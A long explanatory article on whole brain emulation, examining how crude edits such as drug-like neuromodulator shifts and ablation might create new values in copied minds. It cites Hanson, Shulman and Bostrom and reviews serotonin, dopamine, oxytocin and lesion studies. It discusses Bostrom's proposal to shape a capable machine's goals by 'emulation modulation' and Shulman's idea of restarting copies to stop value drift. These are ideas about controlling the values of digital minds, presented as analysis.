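# Crude Brain Edits as a Source of New Values in Emulated Minds

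## Emulated minds, exact copies and the need for new variation

Whole brain emulation would reproduce the activity of a particular person's brain in software, closely enough that the software would behave as that person would. Nobody has yet built such software, which older writing calls an upload and some later writing calls an em. It interests economists and philosophers because software can be copied exactly, so one person could become the starting point for a very large population. Some of them have asked how the preferences and morals of such a population might change over time. One answer they have considered is that somebody will alter the software directly, with tools about as precise as a drug or a surgeon's knife.

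In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson described emulation in the form that most later writers start from. Neuroscientists first learn to model small units of the brain (a synapse, a cell, a cluster of cells) well enough to predict how each unit's state changes when other units act on it. They then take apart one real brain, record the state and connections of every unit, and run a model of the whole brain on a computer. If the models of the units are good enough, the emulation should respond to what it sees and hears much as the person did. This procedure doesn't require anyone to know how the brain works above the level of the units, or where in it a dislike of cruelty resides. Hanson compared it to porting software, where a programmer who understands the language of an old program can move it to a new machine without understanding the program.

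So the owner of an emulation would have access to every number in it but very little idea what most of them do. It would be easy to change the mind but hard to change it in an intended direction, and most of the difficulties with edits result from this.

### How far emulation has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means available, while an emulation reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. The distinction matters for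 edits because the diary model has no dopamine system to turn up or frontal lobe to damage.

By that standard, the field is at the stage of worms and flies. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no one had yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The closest recordings covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the nervous system in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Complete wiring diagrams existed for the worm and the fruit fly. The largest human brain sample mapped at the level of synapses was about 1 mm³ of cortex, in which researchers had fully checked 104 neurons. Most models also left out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how strongly many neurons respond. A newer wiring diagram, of the male fruit fly's central nervous system, led to many online demonstrations in 2026 in which virtual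 flies appeared to play video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies", because a wiring diagram gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, nor the electrical properties of the cells. Max Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, writes in Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer* that he expects a human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades, though not in the next few years. Until then, any claim about how an edited emulation would behave has to rest on argument, on what drugs and injuries do to living brains, on animal genetics, or on experiments with much simpler programs.

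### Copying, saving and restarting

A computer that can read out an emulation's state can also write that state into a second machine. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the two minds would be identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differed. The saved state from which copies start is called a *template*. Its owner can store it indefinitely and run it as often as the hardware allows. Each new copy wakes with the template's memories but no memory of what earlier copies experienced.

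Much of the economic interest in emulation comes from the ability to make exact copies. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of an economy run by emulations, estimates that they could afford to archive themselves at least once every five minutes of subjective time. He expects employers to train one emulation for a job and then make many copies of it. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how a firm could save an emulation's state at regular intervals and find the one from which it worked best. The firm could then start a new copy from that state for every short task and delete the copy when the task was done. For a longer job, the firm would let one copy learn the background, save its state again, and start new copies from that state to do the parts of the job.

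Shulman thought restarting could limit changes in copies' values as well as fatigue. Copies that run for long enough may come to want different things from the original. If an organisation runs each copy for a limited time and then replaces it with a fresh one from the same saved state, these changes do not accumulate, and the organisation can employ any number of workers whose loyalties it has already tested.

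Exact copies also allow better-controlled experiments. A psychologist who gives a person a drug can never learn how that person would have behaved on the same morning without it. With an emulated mind, an experimenter can run two copies of the same template, one with a change and one without. If both copies receive identical inputs and the software draws the same random numbers, any difference between them comes from that change.

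### Why selection among identical copies stalls

A footnote to Hanson's 1994 essay defines *values* as "all preferences, desires, moral convictions, etc.", which includes a taste for long hours and a horror of being deleted as well as the belief that lying is wrong. A difference between emulations is *heritable* if it is part of the saved state from which later copies start. Human children inherit their parents' values imperfectly, through genes and upbringing, and Hanson noted that copying would transmit values far more reliably. *Selection* is any process that gives some saved states more copies than others, such as an employer choosing among candidates or a market in which emulations that earn more can pay for more copies of themselves.

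Selection sorts the differences it finds. It has no means of producing any, and a population that descends from one template begins without any.

In an example with invented numbers, a firm runs a thousand copies of one template and wants its workers to be more patient with dull work. Every copy starts with the template's patience score of 50. After a week the scores range from 42 to 58, because one copy had a pleasant supervisor and another got a maddening batch of invoices. The firm keeps the ten most patient copies, whose scores average 57, and deletes the rest. Satisfied with these ten, it decides the template is a good one and fills all thousand places from it again on Monday. The average that week is 50, and it will still be 50 after a hundred weeks of this policy, however strict the firm is about which copies it keeps.

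Animal breeders calculate the improvement from one round of selection by multiplying the heritable share of the variation by the advantage of the chosen parents over the average. The chosen copies had an advantage of 7 points, but the heritable share was zero because the copies' differences all arose after the firm had saved the template, and restarting erased them.

The obvious fix is to save the ten winners as they are on Friday and copy those. This makes a week's experience heritable, and the average may well rise, though probably by less than 7 points, because high scores partly reflect a good week, which doesn't last. The winners are also older than the template was. In his 2016 book, Hanson supposes that a brain grows less flexible as it adapts to its work, so that after a few subjective centuries an emulation can no longer compete with younger ones. If so, every improvement gained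 through experience uses up some of that span. There is presumably also a limit to how patient a given adult can become by working on invoices, whether for a month or a hundred months.

### Where new differences could come from

If the firm wants to go further, it needs differences in the template itself. Emulations can differ because different people were scanned, because copies have had different experiences, or because someone has edited them.

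Differences among the people available for scanning are the *standing variation* of an emulated population, a term borrowed from genetics. This variation is large at first, since people disagree about nearly everything, but selection uses it up quickly. Hanson argued in 1994 that the population would soon consist mostly of copies of the few early emulations with the most extreme values, meaning capable people willing to work for the lowest wages. After that, he wrote, change could go no faster than people's values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. Scanning more people would add variation, but only in the form of dispositions that some living person already has.

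Experience can change emulated minds more than one might expect, because an emulation could live for several subjective centuries or work alongside a million copies of itself, which no human has done. Hanson guessed that a member of a million-copy family would try especially hard to differ from the others, by analogy with identical twins, who he said differ more when they live together than when they grow up apart. Still, experience changes a mind only through the learning mechanisms it already has, so someone indifferent to praise won't become a different person by receiving a lot of it.

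An *edit* is a deliberate change to an emulation's parameters or structure that acts directly on those mechanisms. It could set the brain's response to dopamine at a level that no living person has, or remove a connection that every living person has. So only edits can supply a disposition that none of the scanned people had and that no training would have brought out in them. It is easy to put a brain in a state no human has been in, but the firm needs an edit that changes the trait it cares about and leaves the worker able to work. The argument so far does not show how often edits do both.

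Edits also solve the problem of inheritance. Suppose the firm makes a thousand copies of its template, edits each one differently, and the ten best again average 57. Whatever part of their advantage comes from the edits is already in their settings, so the firm can apply the ten successful edits to the original template, at its original age, and start the next thousand copies from there.

Porting a brain requires no knowledge of how its circuits produce thought, so the first edits would be *crude edits*, which are made without that knowledge and judged by their results. The *toolkit* is the set of edits possible at a given time. Three kinds of edit seem possible from the start, because they need only the unit-level knowledge already required to build the emulation.

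- Shifting a neuromodulator means raising or lowering the response to a chemical such as dopamine or serotonin, across the whole emulation or in one region, much as a psychiatric drug does.
- Ablation means removing or silencing a group of neurons or connections, as a stroke or an operation does in a living brain.
- Parameter noise means making small random changes to many of the emulation's numerical settings at once, which is the nearest of the three to genetic mutation.

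A programmer could make similar edits to a ported program by changing a constant wherever it occurs, deleting a routine, or corrupting scattered values, and then run it to see what happens. But shifting a neuromodulator is possible only if the emulation includes neuromodulators, and most of the models that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed do not.

### A short history of the idea

Hanson briefly raised the possibility in his 1994 essay. He wrote that values might change even faster if someone altered emulations by crude means, such as software equivalents of mind-altering drugs or even torture, and could repeat each trial on copies that all began in the same state. He did not advocate such experiments, but thought someone would probably carry them out if they were effective. He also suspected they would be unnecessary because ordinary human values already vary enough. He did not estimate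 how many modifications would work or how much they would change anyone's values.

In *The Transhumanist Reader*, Randal Koene dates the phrase "whole brain emulation" to early 2000, when he proposed it on a mailing list because he thought "mind uploading" better described transferring a mind than copying a brain's functions.

Shulman's 2010 paper turned Hanson's remark into something like a research programme, although his first concern was productivity. He proposed giving thousands or millions of copies of one emulation different kinds of teaching, testing them all, and building the template for the next "generation" from the best. He then applied the same scheme to alterations of the emulation's software that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expected most such alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, so the scheme depends on being able to delete the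 failures and reuse their hardware. Some successful alterations would work only in copies of the person they were tested on, and others would carry over to unrelated emulations.

In his paper, Shulman suggested that the same methods could produce emulations with motives their makers trust, which is deliberate selection on values. He also warned that under fierce competition emulations might have to adopt alterations that raise output at some risk of insanity or changed values. Any new values would then be a side effect of edits chosen to raise output. This route seems at least as likely as deliberate selection, since output is much easier to measure than conviction.

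By 2016, Hanson was assuming in his scenario that emulations could be edited, but only in limited ways. Because complex brains remain poorly understood in that scenario, emulations "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks". The book says that by the time 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks are available, nearly all wages will have fallen to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an emulation. The figure of 1,000 tweaks is a round number from an economic argument, and no experiment on a brain or a model of one supports it. Hanson had already written in his 1994 essay that the period he was describing, and crude edits with it, would end once people understood the brain's high-level organisation well enough to modify it substantially, by merging copies or splitting off parts of minds.

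## Adjusting neuromodulators

Of the three kinds of crude edit, adjusting neuromodulators has the most human evidence, because doctors already do this with drugs. Millions of people take medicines that raise serotonin or imitate dopamine. Researchers have also given some of these medicines to healthy volunteers and studied their moral and financial choices. This evidence doesn't come from emulations, but it gives a rough idea of how a person's choices change when one chemical signal grows stronger throughout the brain.

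### How the chemical works

Most signals between neurons are quick and local. One cell releases a chemical onto the next, channels in the receiving cell open, and within a few thousandths of a second that cell becomes more or less likely to fire. Neuromodulators act more slowly and reach much further. For example, the cells that make serotonin sit in a few small clusters in the brainstem, and their fibres branch through almost the whole brain. When these cells fire, serotonin spreads into the space around the fibres and attaches to receptors, proteins on the surface of other cells. Most of these receptors start a chain of reactions inside the cell, rather than opening a channel directly. The reactions change how readily the cell fires (its excitability) or how much its connections strengthen and weaken with use (its plasticity). A transporter protein then pumps the serotonin back into the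 fibres that released it.

A neuromodulator carries little detailed information, and its effect depends on the cell that receives it. The same chemical can make some cells more excitable and others less so, because they have different types of receptor.

Drugs act on different steps of this sequence. Citalopram, a common antidepressant, blocks the transporter, so serotonin stays outside the cells for longer. The brain converts levodopa into dopamine. Dopamine agonists, which doctors prescribe for Parkinson's disease, activate dopamine receptors even when no dopamine is present.

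### The matching edit

A simple model shows what a programmer would change. In it, fibres release a neuromodulator at rate R, and each second transporters remove a fixed fraction u of what is present. The concentration c settles where release equals removal, so c = R/u. A cell whose receptors have strength w responds to an input I as if it were (1 + wc)I, where w is negative for receptors that lower excitability.

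The programmer can multiply R, u or w by a constant, either across the whole brain or in one region. Halving u doubles the concentration, which is roughly how citalopram works. Doubling R also doubles the average level. Doubling w for one receptor type strengthens the signal at those receptors only, which few drugs do cleanly.

Imitating an agonist takes a slightly different edit, because an agonist adds a constant amount of stimulation instead of multiplying what is there. Dopamine cells fire steadily at a low rate and add short bursts when, for example, a reward turns out better than expected. A multiplier enlarges this background and the bursts in proportion, while an added constant raises the background without making the bursts rise any further above it. An emulation's owner could make either edit. Citalopram and levodopa are better guides to the effects of multiplying, and agonists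 to the effects of adding a constant.

### What the emulation must contain

Adjusting neuromodulators works only if the emulation tracks how much of each one is present, where it goes, how quickly it disappears, which receptors each cell carries and what those receptors do. A wiring diagram contains very little of this information.

A builder might take a shortcut by measuring how responsive each cell was at the moment of the scan and storing the result as a constant. The person's serotonin level that day would then be mixed into millions of numbers, leaving no serotonin variable to multiply. The emulation's mood would presumably also be stuck. Hanson thought in 1994 that emulations that got details such as the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong would probably go crazy or attempt suicide. If he was right, nobody could use the shortcut version for long, and any emulation fit for work would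 have adjustable neuromodulators. The same reasoning suggests that adjusting them is dangerous, since it disturbs the system that keeps the emulation sane.

### Bostrom's proposal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed edits of this sort, which he called "emulation modulation", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as a way to give a very capable machine acceptable goals. An emulation starts with the goals of the person it came from, so its makers could adjust those instead of writing new ones. Bostrom suggested doing this with the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs. Drugs can already alter people's motives to a limited extent, and he expected emulation to speed up the search for better drugs, because experimenters could run controlled trials and reach every part of the brain directly. He left open whether the results would be precise enough to keep an emulation safe if somebody later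 raised its abilities far above the human level, and he recognised that the experiments would raise ethical problems.

The obvious objection is that adjusting neuromodulators is probably too imprecise for Bostrom's purpose, which requires goals that hold up in situations nobody has tried. A change in serotonin seems unlikely to turn someone's rough concern for human welfare into exactly the concern the makers intended. If neuroscientists knew enough to find a setting that did this, they could probably specify goals in a better way.

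The objection is weaker when an employer is selecting among edited copies. The employer needs only some edits to move the *target trait*, the disposition it is trying to change, in the right direction, and it can delete the copies in which they don't. Blunt tools may be good enough for this, depending on how much and how consistently they change people, and on what else they disturb.

### Serotonin and the price of a shock

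In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Crockett, Clark and colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram and asked them to judge moral dilemmas. In a typical dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless somebody pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. According to NEJM Clinician, only 24 people took part, in a double-blind, placebo-controlled, crossover design, where each person takes every treatment at different times. The comparison drug was atomoxetine, which acts on a different neuromodulator, noradrenaline.

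People on citalopram were less willing to approve of killing one person to save several. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) adds that the drug had this effect only when the harm was personal and vivid, as in pushing a man off a bridge, and that it had almost no effect on volunteers who scored low on an empathy questionnaire.

Answers to hypothetical trolley problems are weak evidence of how people would act. *Normal Human Variation*, a philosophical article on moral enhancement, discusses the worry that citalopram would have discouraged the passenger who overpowered a terrorist on a flight. It argues that the dilemmas involve harm to innocent people, often with no agreed right answer, so it would be rash to conclude that the drug makes people unwilling to stop an attacker.

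Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) later used real electric shocks in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*. They analysed 89 healthy adults who had taken either 30 mg of citalopram or a placebo, and another 86 who had taken either 150 mg of levodopa or a placebo. They first set the shocks at a level each volunteer found mildly painful but tolerable. Each volunteer then made 172 choices between less money with fewer shocks and more money with more shocks. The money always went to the volunteer, but the shocks went to the volunteer in half the choices and to an anonymous stranger in the other half. At the end a computer picked one choice and carried it out.

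The team fitted a formula to each person's choices. Without its correction for loss aversion, the value of switching from one option to the other is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ is the person's aversion to harm. Someone with κ = 0 would accept any number of shocks to make a profit. Someone with κ close to 1 would give up a great deal to avoid a single shock. The two terms balance when Δm/Δs = κ/(1 − κ), so κ amounts to a price per shock. Each person had one κ for shocks to themselves and another for shocks to the stranger, and the formula correctly predicted about 84% of choices.

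On placebo, the price was 35p for a shock to oneself and 44p for a shock to the stranger. On citalopram, it was 60p and 73p, about 1.7 times as much, though Crockett's team describes the price as nearly doubling. Over the whole session, people on citalopram chose about 30 fewer shocks for themselves and 35 fewer for strangers.

The test statistics in the paper imply that citalopram raised κ by 0.59 of a standard deviation for shocks to oneself and 0.48 for shocks to others. If κ follows a bell curve, choosing the more harm-averse of two random people gives an average gain of 0.56 of a standard deviation. So an employer who wanted emulations that were reluctant to hurt strangers could gain about as much by scanning two people and keeping the more harm-averse one as by making this edit. The edit would still be useful because the employer could apply it to the person it had already chosen, once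 selecting among people offered no further gains.

The evidence on dose is limited. Lighter volunteers, who received more citalopram per kilogram, showed a larger effect, which is consistent with a graded response. But body weight may itself affect the serotonin system, and the team tested only one dose of each drug, so we can't assume that quadrupling an emulation's serotonin would quadruple the price it puts on a shock.

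### What else serotonin moves

In the 2015 experiment, citalopram did not change the volunteers' pain thresholds or their aversion to losses, and they couldn't tell whether they had taken the drug or the placebo. They rated themselves somewhat more "feeble", "troubled" and "incompetent" on the drug, but none of these changes remained statistically significant after correction for the number of feelings tested. An edited emulation might likewise not know that it had changed, in which case its owner would have to test it rather than ask it.

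It is less clear that citalopram made anyone kinder. The drug increased the money people would give up to avoid a shock to themselves by as much as the money they would give up to spare a stranger. In their 2013 review, Siegel and Crockett proposed that serotonin increases the value people place on what happens to others. They also described evidence that serotonin has a more basic effect, helping people hold back when they expect something unpleasant. When experimenters lowered volunteers' serotonin, the volunteers stopped hesitating in the presence of unpleasant cues, even when hesitating made no difference to whether they would be punished. After the 2015 results, Crockett and colleagues favoured a general effect on how the brain weighs bad outcomes against good ones. If they are right, an employer who used this edit to get a gentler worker would get one who is more cautious in general,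 including in jobs where caution is expensive.

Serotonin also affects how people respond to unfairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. People on citalopram rejected fewer unfair offers, and people with lowered serotonin rejected more. Siegel and Crockett interpret this as a stronger regard for the other player, but an employer might be more interested in the edited worker's willingness to accept a bad deal.

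Brain scans from the same line of research suggest how a regional edit could separate some of these effects. Lowering serotonin weakened the response to fair offers in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, and strengthened the response in the neighbouring dorsal striatum when people rejected unfair ones. The volunteers whose dorsal striatum response changed most also changed most in how often they rejected offers. A multiplier confined to the dorsal striatum might therefore make an emulation less vindictive without affecting how much it enjoys fair treatment. No drug taken by mouth can test this, and the scans alone can't establish that the region causes the behaviour.

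The link between serotonin and aggression is fairly consistent in direction across many studies, but its size varies widely. Siegel and Crockett cite a meta-analysis of 175 independent samples, with more than 6,500 participants, which found that lower serotonin reliably goes with more aggression but could not identify which factors explained the variation.

### Dopamine in volunteers and in patients

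Levodopa had a weaker effect than citalopram in the 2015 experiment. It didn't significantly change how much people paid to prevent shocks to themselves or to a stranger when each was analyzed separately. On placebo, people paid about 10p more per shock to spare a stranger than to spare themselves, but on levodopa this difference disappeared. People on levodopa gave the stranger an average of ten more shocks over the session than people on placebo did. The levodopa result was barely significant (p = 0.04), and a direct comparison of the two drugs on the same measure was not significant (p = 0.15). It would therefore be a mistake to treat dopamine as a known way to control selfishness.

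Levodopa also affects learning. *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning* describes a test of both drugs on 90 healthy volunteers. People normally find it easier to learn to act for a reward, or to hold still to avoid a punishment, than to hold still for a reward or act to avoid a punishment. Levodopa weakened this tendency. An employer who raised dopamine to change an emulation's regard for others would also change how it learns a new job.

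The most dramatic evidence comes from Parkinson's disease, in which the cells that make dopamine die. Doctors had noticed that some patients on dopamine agonists began to gamble, shop or eat compulsively. *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Koester, Potenza et al., 2010) describes a study of 3,090 patients that measured how common this was. The interviewers did not know which patients were taking which drugs. HealthDay (2010) reports that the patients came from 46 centres in the United States and Canada, and that 13.6% had at least one of four disorders: compulsive shopping (5.7%), gambling (5%), binge eating (4.3%) and compulsive sexual behaviour (3.5%).

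About 17% of patients on agonists had a compulsion, compared with 7% of the others, according to MDedge's report of an earlier conference presentation of the data. Compulsive buying affected 7.2% of patients on agonists and 2.9% of the rest, and binge eating 5.6% and 1.7%. If the drugs caused the whole gap, about one patient in ten on an agonist had a compulsion because of the drug. That is uncertain, because Weintraub's team observed patients at a single point in time and did not assign the drugs at random. Doctors may give agonists to patients who differ in other ways, such as age. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* notes that the drugs' manufacturers supported the study.

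Roughly 83% of the patients on agonists had none of the four disorders, and doctors can monitor patients for them. But copies of one template all have the same brain, so they would largely share its susceptibility or lack of it. An edit that is safe for most people could therefore harm an entire workforce at once. Circumstances would also matter, since a copy can't become a gambler without access to gambling.

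The same kind of drug also gave different people different obsessions. Stimulating dopamine receptors more strongly seems to have intensified the pursuit of some reward without determining which one. An employer who used this method to make an emulation work compulsively might instead give it another compulsion, such as shopping.

Such changes also tend to come with other problems. A follow-up from the same research programme, *Impulse control disorders in parkinson disease: A multicenter case-control study*, compared 282 patients who had one of the disorders with 282 who did not, matched for age, sex and agonist treatment. Those with a disorder reported more difficulty with daily functioning. Some of that difficulty may result from the compulsion, as debts do, and not from a separate effect of the drug, but an employer would object to the lost work either way.

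### Oxytocin and the trouble with prediction

Oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in childbirth and breastfeeding, also acts as a neuromodulator in the brain. It is a useful case because researchers were once quite sure what it did. *Oxytocin Increases Trust in Humans (2005)*, by Michael Kosfeld and colleagues, described a game in which an investor can transfer money to a stranger, who may return some of the gains or keep everything. Of 29 men who inhaled oxytocin, 13 (45%) sent the maximum amount, compared with 6 of 29 (21%) on placebo.

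Many studies followed, and the finding did not hold up well. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, used a different test, in which volunteers choose how securely to seal an envelope of confidential information about themselves. An earlier experiment with this test had found one of the largest effects of oxytocin on any behaviour. Lane's team tried to reproduce it with 95 participants and then with 61, and failed both times. According to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, six studies had failed to repeat the original result on trust by 2015.

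Ernst Fehr, a co-author of the 2005 study, then joined Carolyn Declerck and others in a much larger trial, with hypotheses and analyses registered in advance. In *Oxytocin and Trust*, their account of the 2020 study, Declerck, Boone and colleagues describe giving 677 men in Germany and Belgium a nasal spray of either oxytocin or salt water. Some of the men met in small groups before playing, as in the 2005 experiment, and the others never saw one another. The team had predicted that oxytocin would increase trust most among the men who had met, but it had no effect on them. Among those who never met, it seemed to increase trust in men who had scored low on a trust questionnaire two weeks earlier, but the team hadn't predicted this and advised caution.

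Two later studies disagree about that last result. Kroll et al. ran a registered replication with 211 participants, then pooled their data with those of 321 participants from Declerck's trial. They found no increase in trust, concluded that any effect was too small to interest most laboratories, and saw no sign that it depended on how trusting people were to begin with. Fehr, Declerck and two colleagues recruited 359 men for their low trust scores and had them play anonymously. In August 2026 the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* reported that the men on oxytocin had entrusted about 15% more money than those on placebo. The difference was almost 17% when the team added comparable men from the earlier study, for a total of 578. The studies differ in design, since Kroll's group set out to repeat the 2005 experiment and did not recruit only distrustful men. After 21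 years of research, the claim that oxytocin increases trust may hold only for certain men in certain situations.

Other findings about oxytocin are similarly conditional. *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder* cites a meta-analysis in which oxytocin raised trust towards members of people's own group but had no effect on trust towards outsiders. Dolan (2026), in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences*, describes a study in which whether oxytocin raised or lowered men's donations depended on how much adversity they had faced as children. A meta-analysis of 11 autism trials, *Optimal dose of oxytocin to improve social impairments and repetitive behaviors*, found no significant overall benefit for social difficulties, and results varied widely between trials. A subgroup on 48 units a day improved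 considerably, but subgroup findings like this often shrink when retested.

Some of this confusion would not apply to emulations. Researchers still disagree about how much of a nasal spray reaches the brain, but an edit would set the strength of every oxytocin receptor exactly. The edit may therefore do more than the spray's failures suggest. Variation between people would also matter less, because an employer with one template only needs to know how that template responds, and could find out by running an edited copy alongside an unedited one. The same edit might be useless in emulations of other people, as Shulman expected of some alterations.

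The employer still couldn't work out in advance which edits to try. Declerck's team made a wrong prediction about oxytocin despite the extensive research on it. Serotonin looks more dependable at present, but the experiments on harm described above involved 24 and 89 people, and the 2005 oxytocin result, from 58 men, looked dependable too.

### Whether the change would last

Single-dose experiments can't show what happens when a change is heritable, as an edit would be, because a drug like citalopram wears off. Crockett's volunteers began the shock task three hours after taking citalopram or one hour after taking levodopa.

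Living brains tend to adjust to a lasting chemical change, which neuroscientists call *homeostatic compensation*. Cells under constant stimulation often remove some of the receptors from their surface. Serotonin cells carry receptors for their own serotonin and fire less when it builds up around them. Many neurons also scale their connections up or down, which keeps their average activity close to its usual level.

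The simple model from earlier shows how the effect of an edit could disappear. A cell's stimulation is the concentration times its number of receptors, n. Suppose n starts at 1, the background concentration is 10, and bursts reach 30. The owner multiplies release by 1.5, which raises the background to 15 and the bursts to 45. If the cell then sheds receptors until its background stimulation is 10 again, n falls to two thirds and stimulation during bursts returns to 30. The cell behaves exactly as it did before, even though the edited number is still in the file.

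If the owner instead adds a constant 10, as an agonist roughly does, the background rises to 20 and the cell removes half its receptors to bring it back to 10. A burst now produces (30 + 10) × ½ = 20, which is twice the background instead of three times. In this model, compensation cancels the effect of a multiplier but leaves a lasting distortion when a constant is added. Real cells are more complicated and often compensate only partially.

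There is little human evidence on repeated doses. One study in Siegel and Crockett's review found that after two weeks on citalopram, people behaved less selfishly in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Adjustment over that time evidently hadn't cancelled the drug's effect. The review points out that it's unclear from the game whether the volunteers cared more about their partners or just expected more cooperation from them. For oxytocin, *Neuropeptidergic systems in psychiatric disorders*, a 2026 review, reports that single and repeated doses affect the brain differently, so the effects of a first dose are a poor guide to those of later ones. Drugs that seem to reopen learning are a separate case, because their lasting effect is whatever the person learned in the meantime.

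An emulation would compensate for an edit only if its builders had modeled compensation. Cells can compensate by changing their receptor numbers over hours to weeks, which a model of only the neurons' electrical activity would leave out. An edit to such an emulation would be permanent, but so would any ordinary disturbance that a living brain would have corrected. If the builders did include compensation, the owner could freeze it or change the level that the cells return to, but this second edit would have side effects of its own.

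The brain's corrective mechanisms evolved to handle disturbances that animals meet, such as ageing, hunger and injury, not a twentyfold change in the rate at which the brain clears serotonin. They may therefore cancel out small edits, while large edits may overwhelm them. The range of edits that last and still leave the emulation able to do its work could be quite narrow, and it may differ from one neuromodulator to another.

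A firm could avoid much of this by running its copies only briefly. If it starts each worker from the same edited template in the morning and deletes it at night, as in Shulman's scheme, the slower adjustments never get far, and the firm sees something like the first-day response every day. Crockett's single doses are the closest available guide to that case. A Parkinson's patient who takes an agonist every day is a better comparison for an emulation meant to hold a job for years.

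## Removing or silencing parts of the brain

Ablation stops chosen cells from affecting the rest of the brain, whereas changing an emulation's serotonin alters how strongly many cells respond. Strokes, tumours, gunshot wounds and surgery have done something similar to living people, and there are many records of what happened to their character afterwards. These records are harder to interpret than drug trials because the injuries weren't assigned at random and doctors mostly write up unusual cases.

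### What the programmer would change

An emulation stores a number for each connection between neurons that sets how strongly one cell affects the other. To ablate a neuron, a programmer sets the numbers for all of its outgoing connections to zero. The neuron may keep firing, but no other cell receives anything from it. The same edit works on a single connection, a region, or every cell of one type throughout the brain.

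Brain injuries are much messier than edits to an emulation. A stroke kills the tissue that depended on a blocked artery, so its borders follow the blood supply. It also cuts long fibres passing through the dead area, which disconnects regions elsewhere. A surgeon can choose the place but may damage other tissue on the way in. In both cases the damage is permanent, and the brain reorganises around it over the following months. The owner of an emulation can draw the border exactly, save the original parameters and restore them an hour later. Restoring them wouldn't undo whatever the emulation learned in that hour, but restarting it from the template would.

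A programmer can disable a group of neurons by setting its output to zero or by freezing the output at its usual value. Suppose a cell fires when its total input exceeds 5. One group of neurons sends it +10 and an inhibitory group sends it −6, so it receives 4 and stays silent. If the programmer zeroes the inhibitory group, the cell receives 10 and fires, so the emulation may do something it never did before. If the programmer instead freezes the inhibitory group's output at −6, the cell stays silent, and the emulation loses only the group's ability to respond to circumstances. The two edits could have quite different effects on behaviour, and a stroke can only do something like zeroing.

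### Silencing neurons in a simulated fly

Nobody can silence parts of an emulated human brain, but neuroscientists have silenced neurons in a software model of a fruit fly's brain. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models 127,400 neurons from a wiring diagram. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, drifts back towards a resting level, and fires if it reaches a threshold. When neuron j fires, it pushes neuron i up or down by an amount w, where w is the number of synapses from j to i, multiplied by +1 if j is excitatory or −1 if it is inhibitory, and by a constant that the team tuned. To silence neuron j, the team removed all of its output, which is the same as setting w to zero for every connection from j.

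Shiu's team started with feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. The team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at eight rates, silenced each of the 200 most responsive neurons in turn, and recorded MN9's firing. They counted a neuron as required if silencing it cut that firing by a fifth or more at any of the eight rates. Of the 47 sugar-responsive neurons that could drive MN9 on their own, only 14 were also required. Silencing generally had the largest effect when the sugar signal was weak, which the team took to mean that the circuit is more redundant when the signal is strong.

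They then tested some predictions in living flies, using a light-sensitive protein that shuts down chosen neurons while a green laser shines on them. The model had predicted that silencing any of six cell types would make flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water, and silencing five of the six did. It had predicted no effect for another five cell types, and four had none. Across 164 testable predictions, including many about switching neurons on, 91% agreed with experiment. That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because in one large screen most cell types had no effect in either the model or the fly. Without that screen, the figure is 84%.

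The model's most useful failure concerned a cell type called Usnea. Silencing it in real flies reduces their response to both sugar and water, but the model predicted no such effect. The team suspected that Usnea works partly through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model omits. When they suppressed a gene needed to make neuropeptides only in those cells, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. An ablation removes only what the builders put into the emulation, so if they left out a cell's chemical signals, silencing it will do too little, and the owner may wrongly conclude that the cell doesn't matter. In the model, neurons also never fire without input, so removing an inhibitory cell often changes nothing. In a real brain, where many cells are always active, it might change a great deal.

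Certain touch-sensing neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming but do not activate it. When the team silenced three inhibitory neurons in the model, the touch-sensing neurons did activate it. The team had not tested this in flies.

A reflex towards sugar is very different from a moral conviction, and the model can't provide evidence about convictions. Later fly simulations have the same gaps in their data, as Mineault complained of the virtual flies of 2026. Evidence about values has to come from injured people.

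### Moral judgement after frontal damage

The best-studied case is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eye sockets needed for normal social emotions. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six patients with damage to this region on both sides. According to Scientific American's *When morality is hard to like*, the comparison groups were healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The six were more willing to approve of harming one person for the sake of several, as in the footbridge dilemma.

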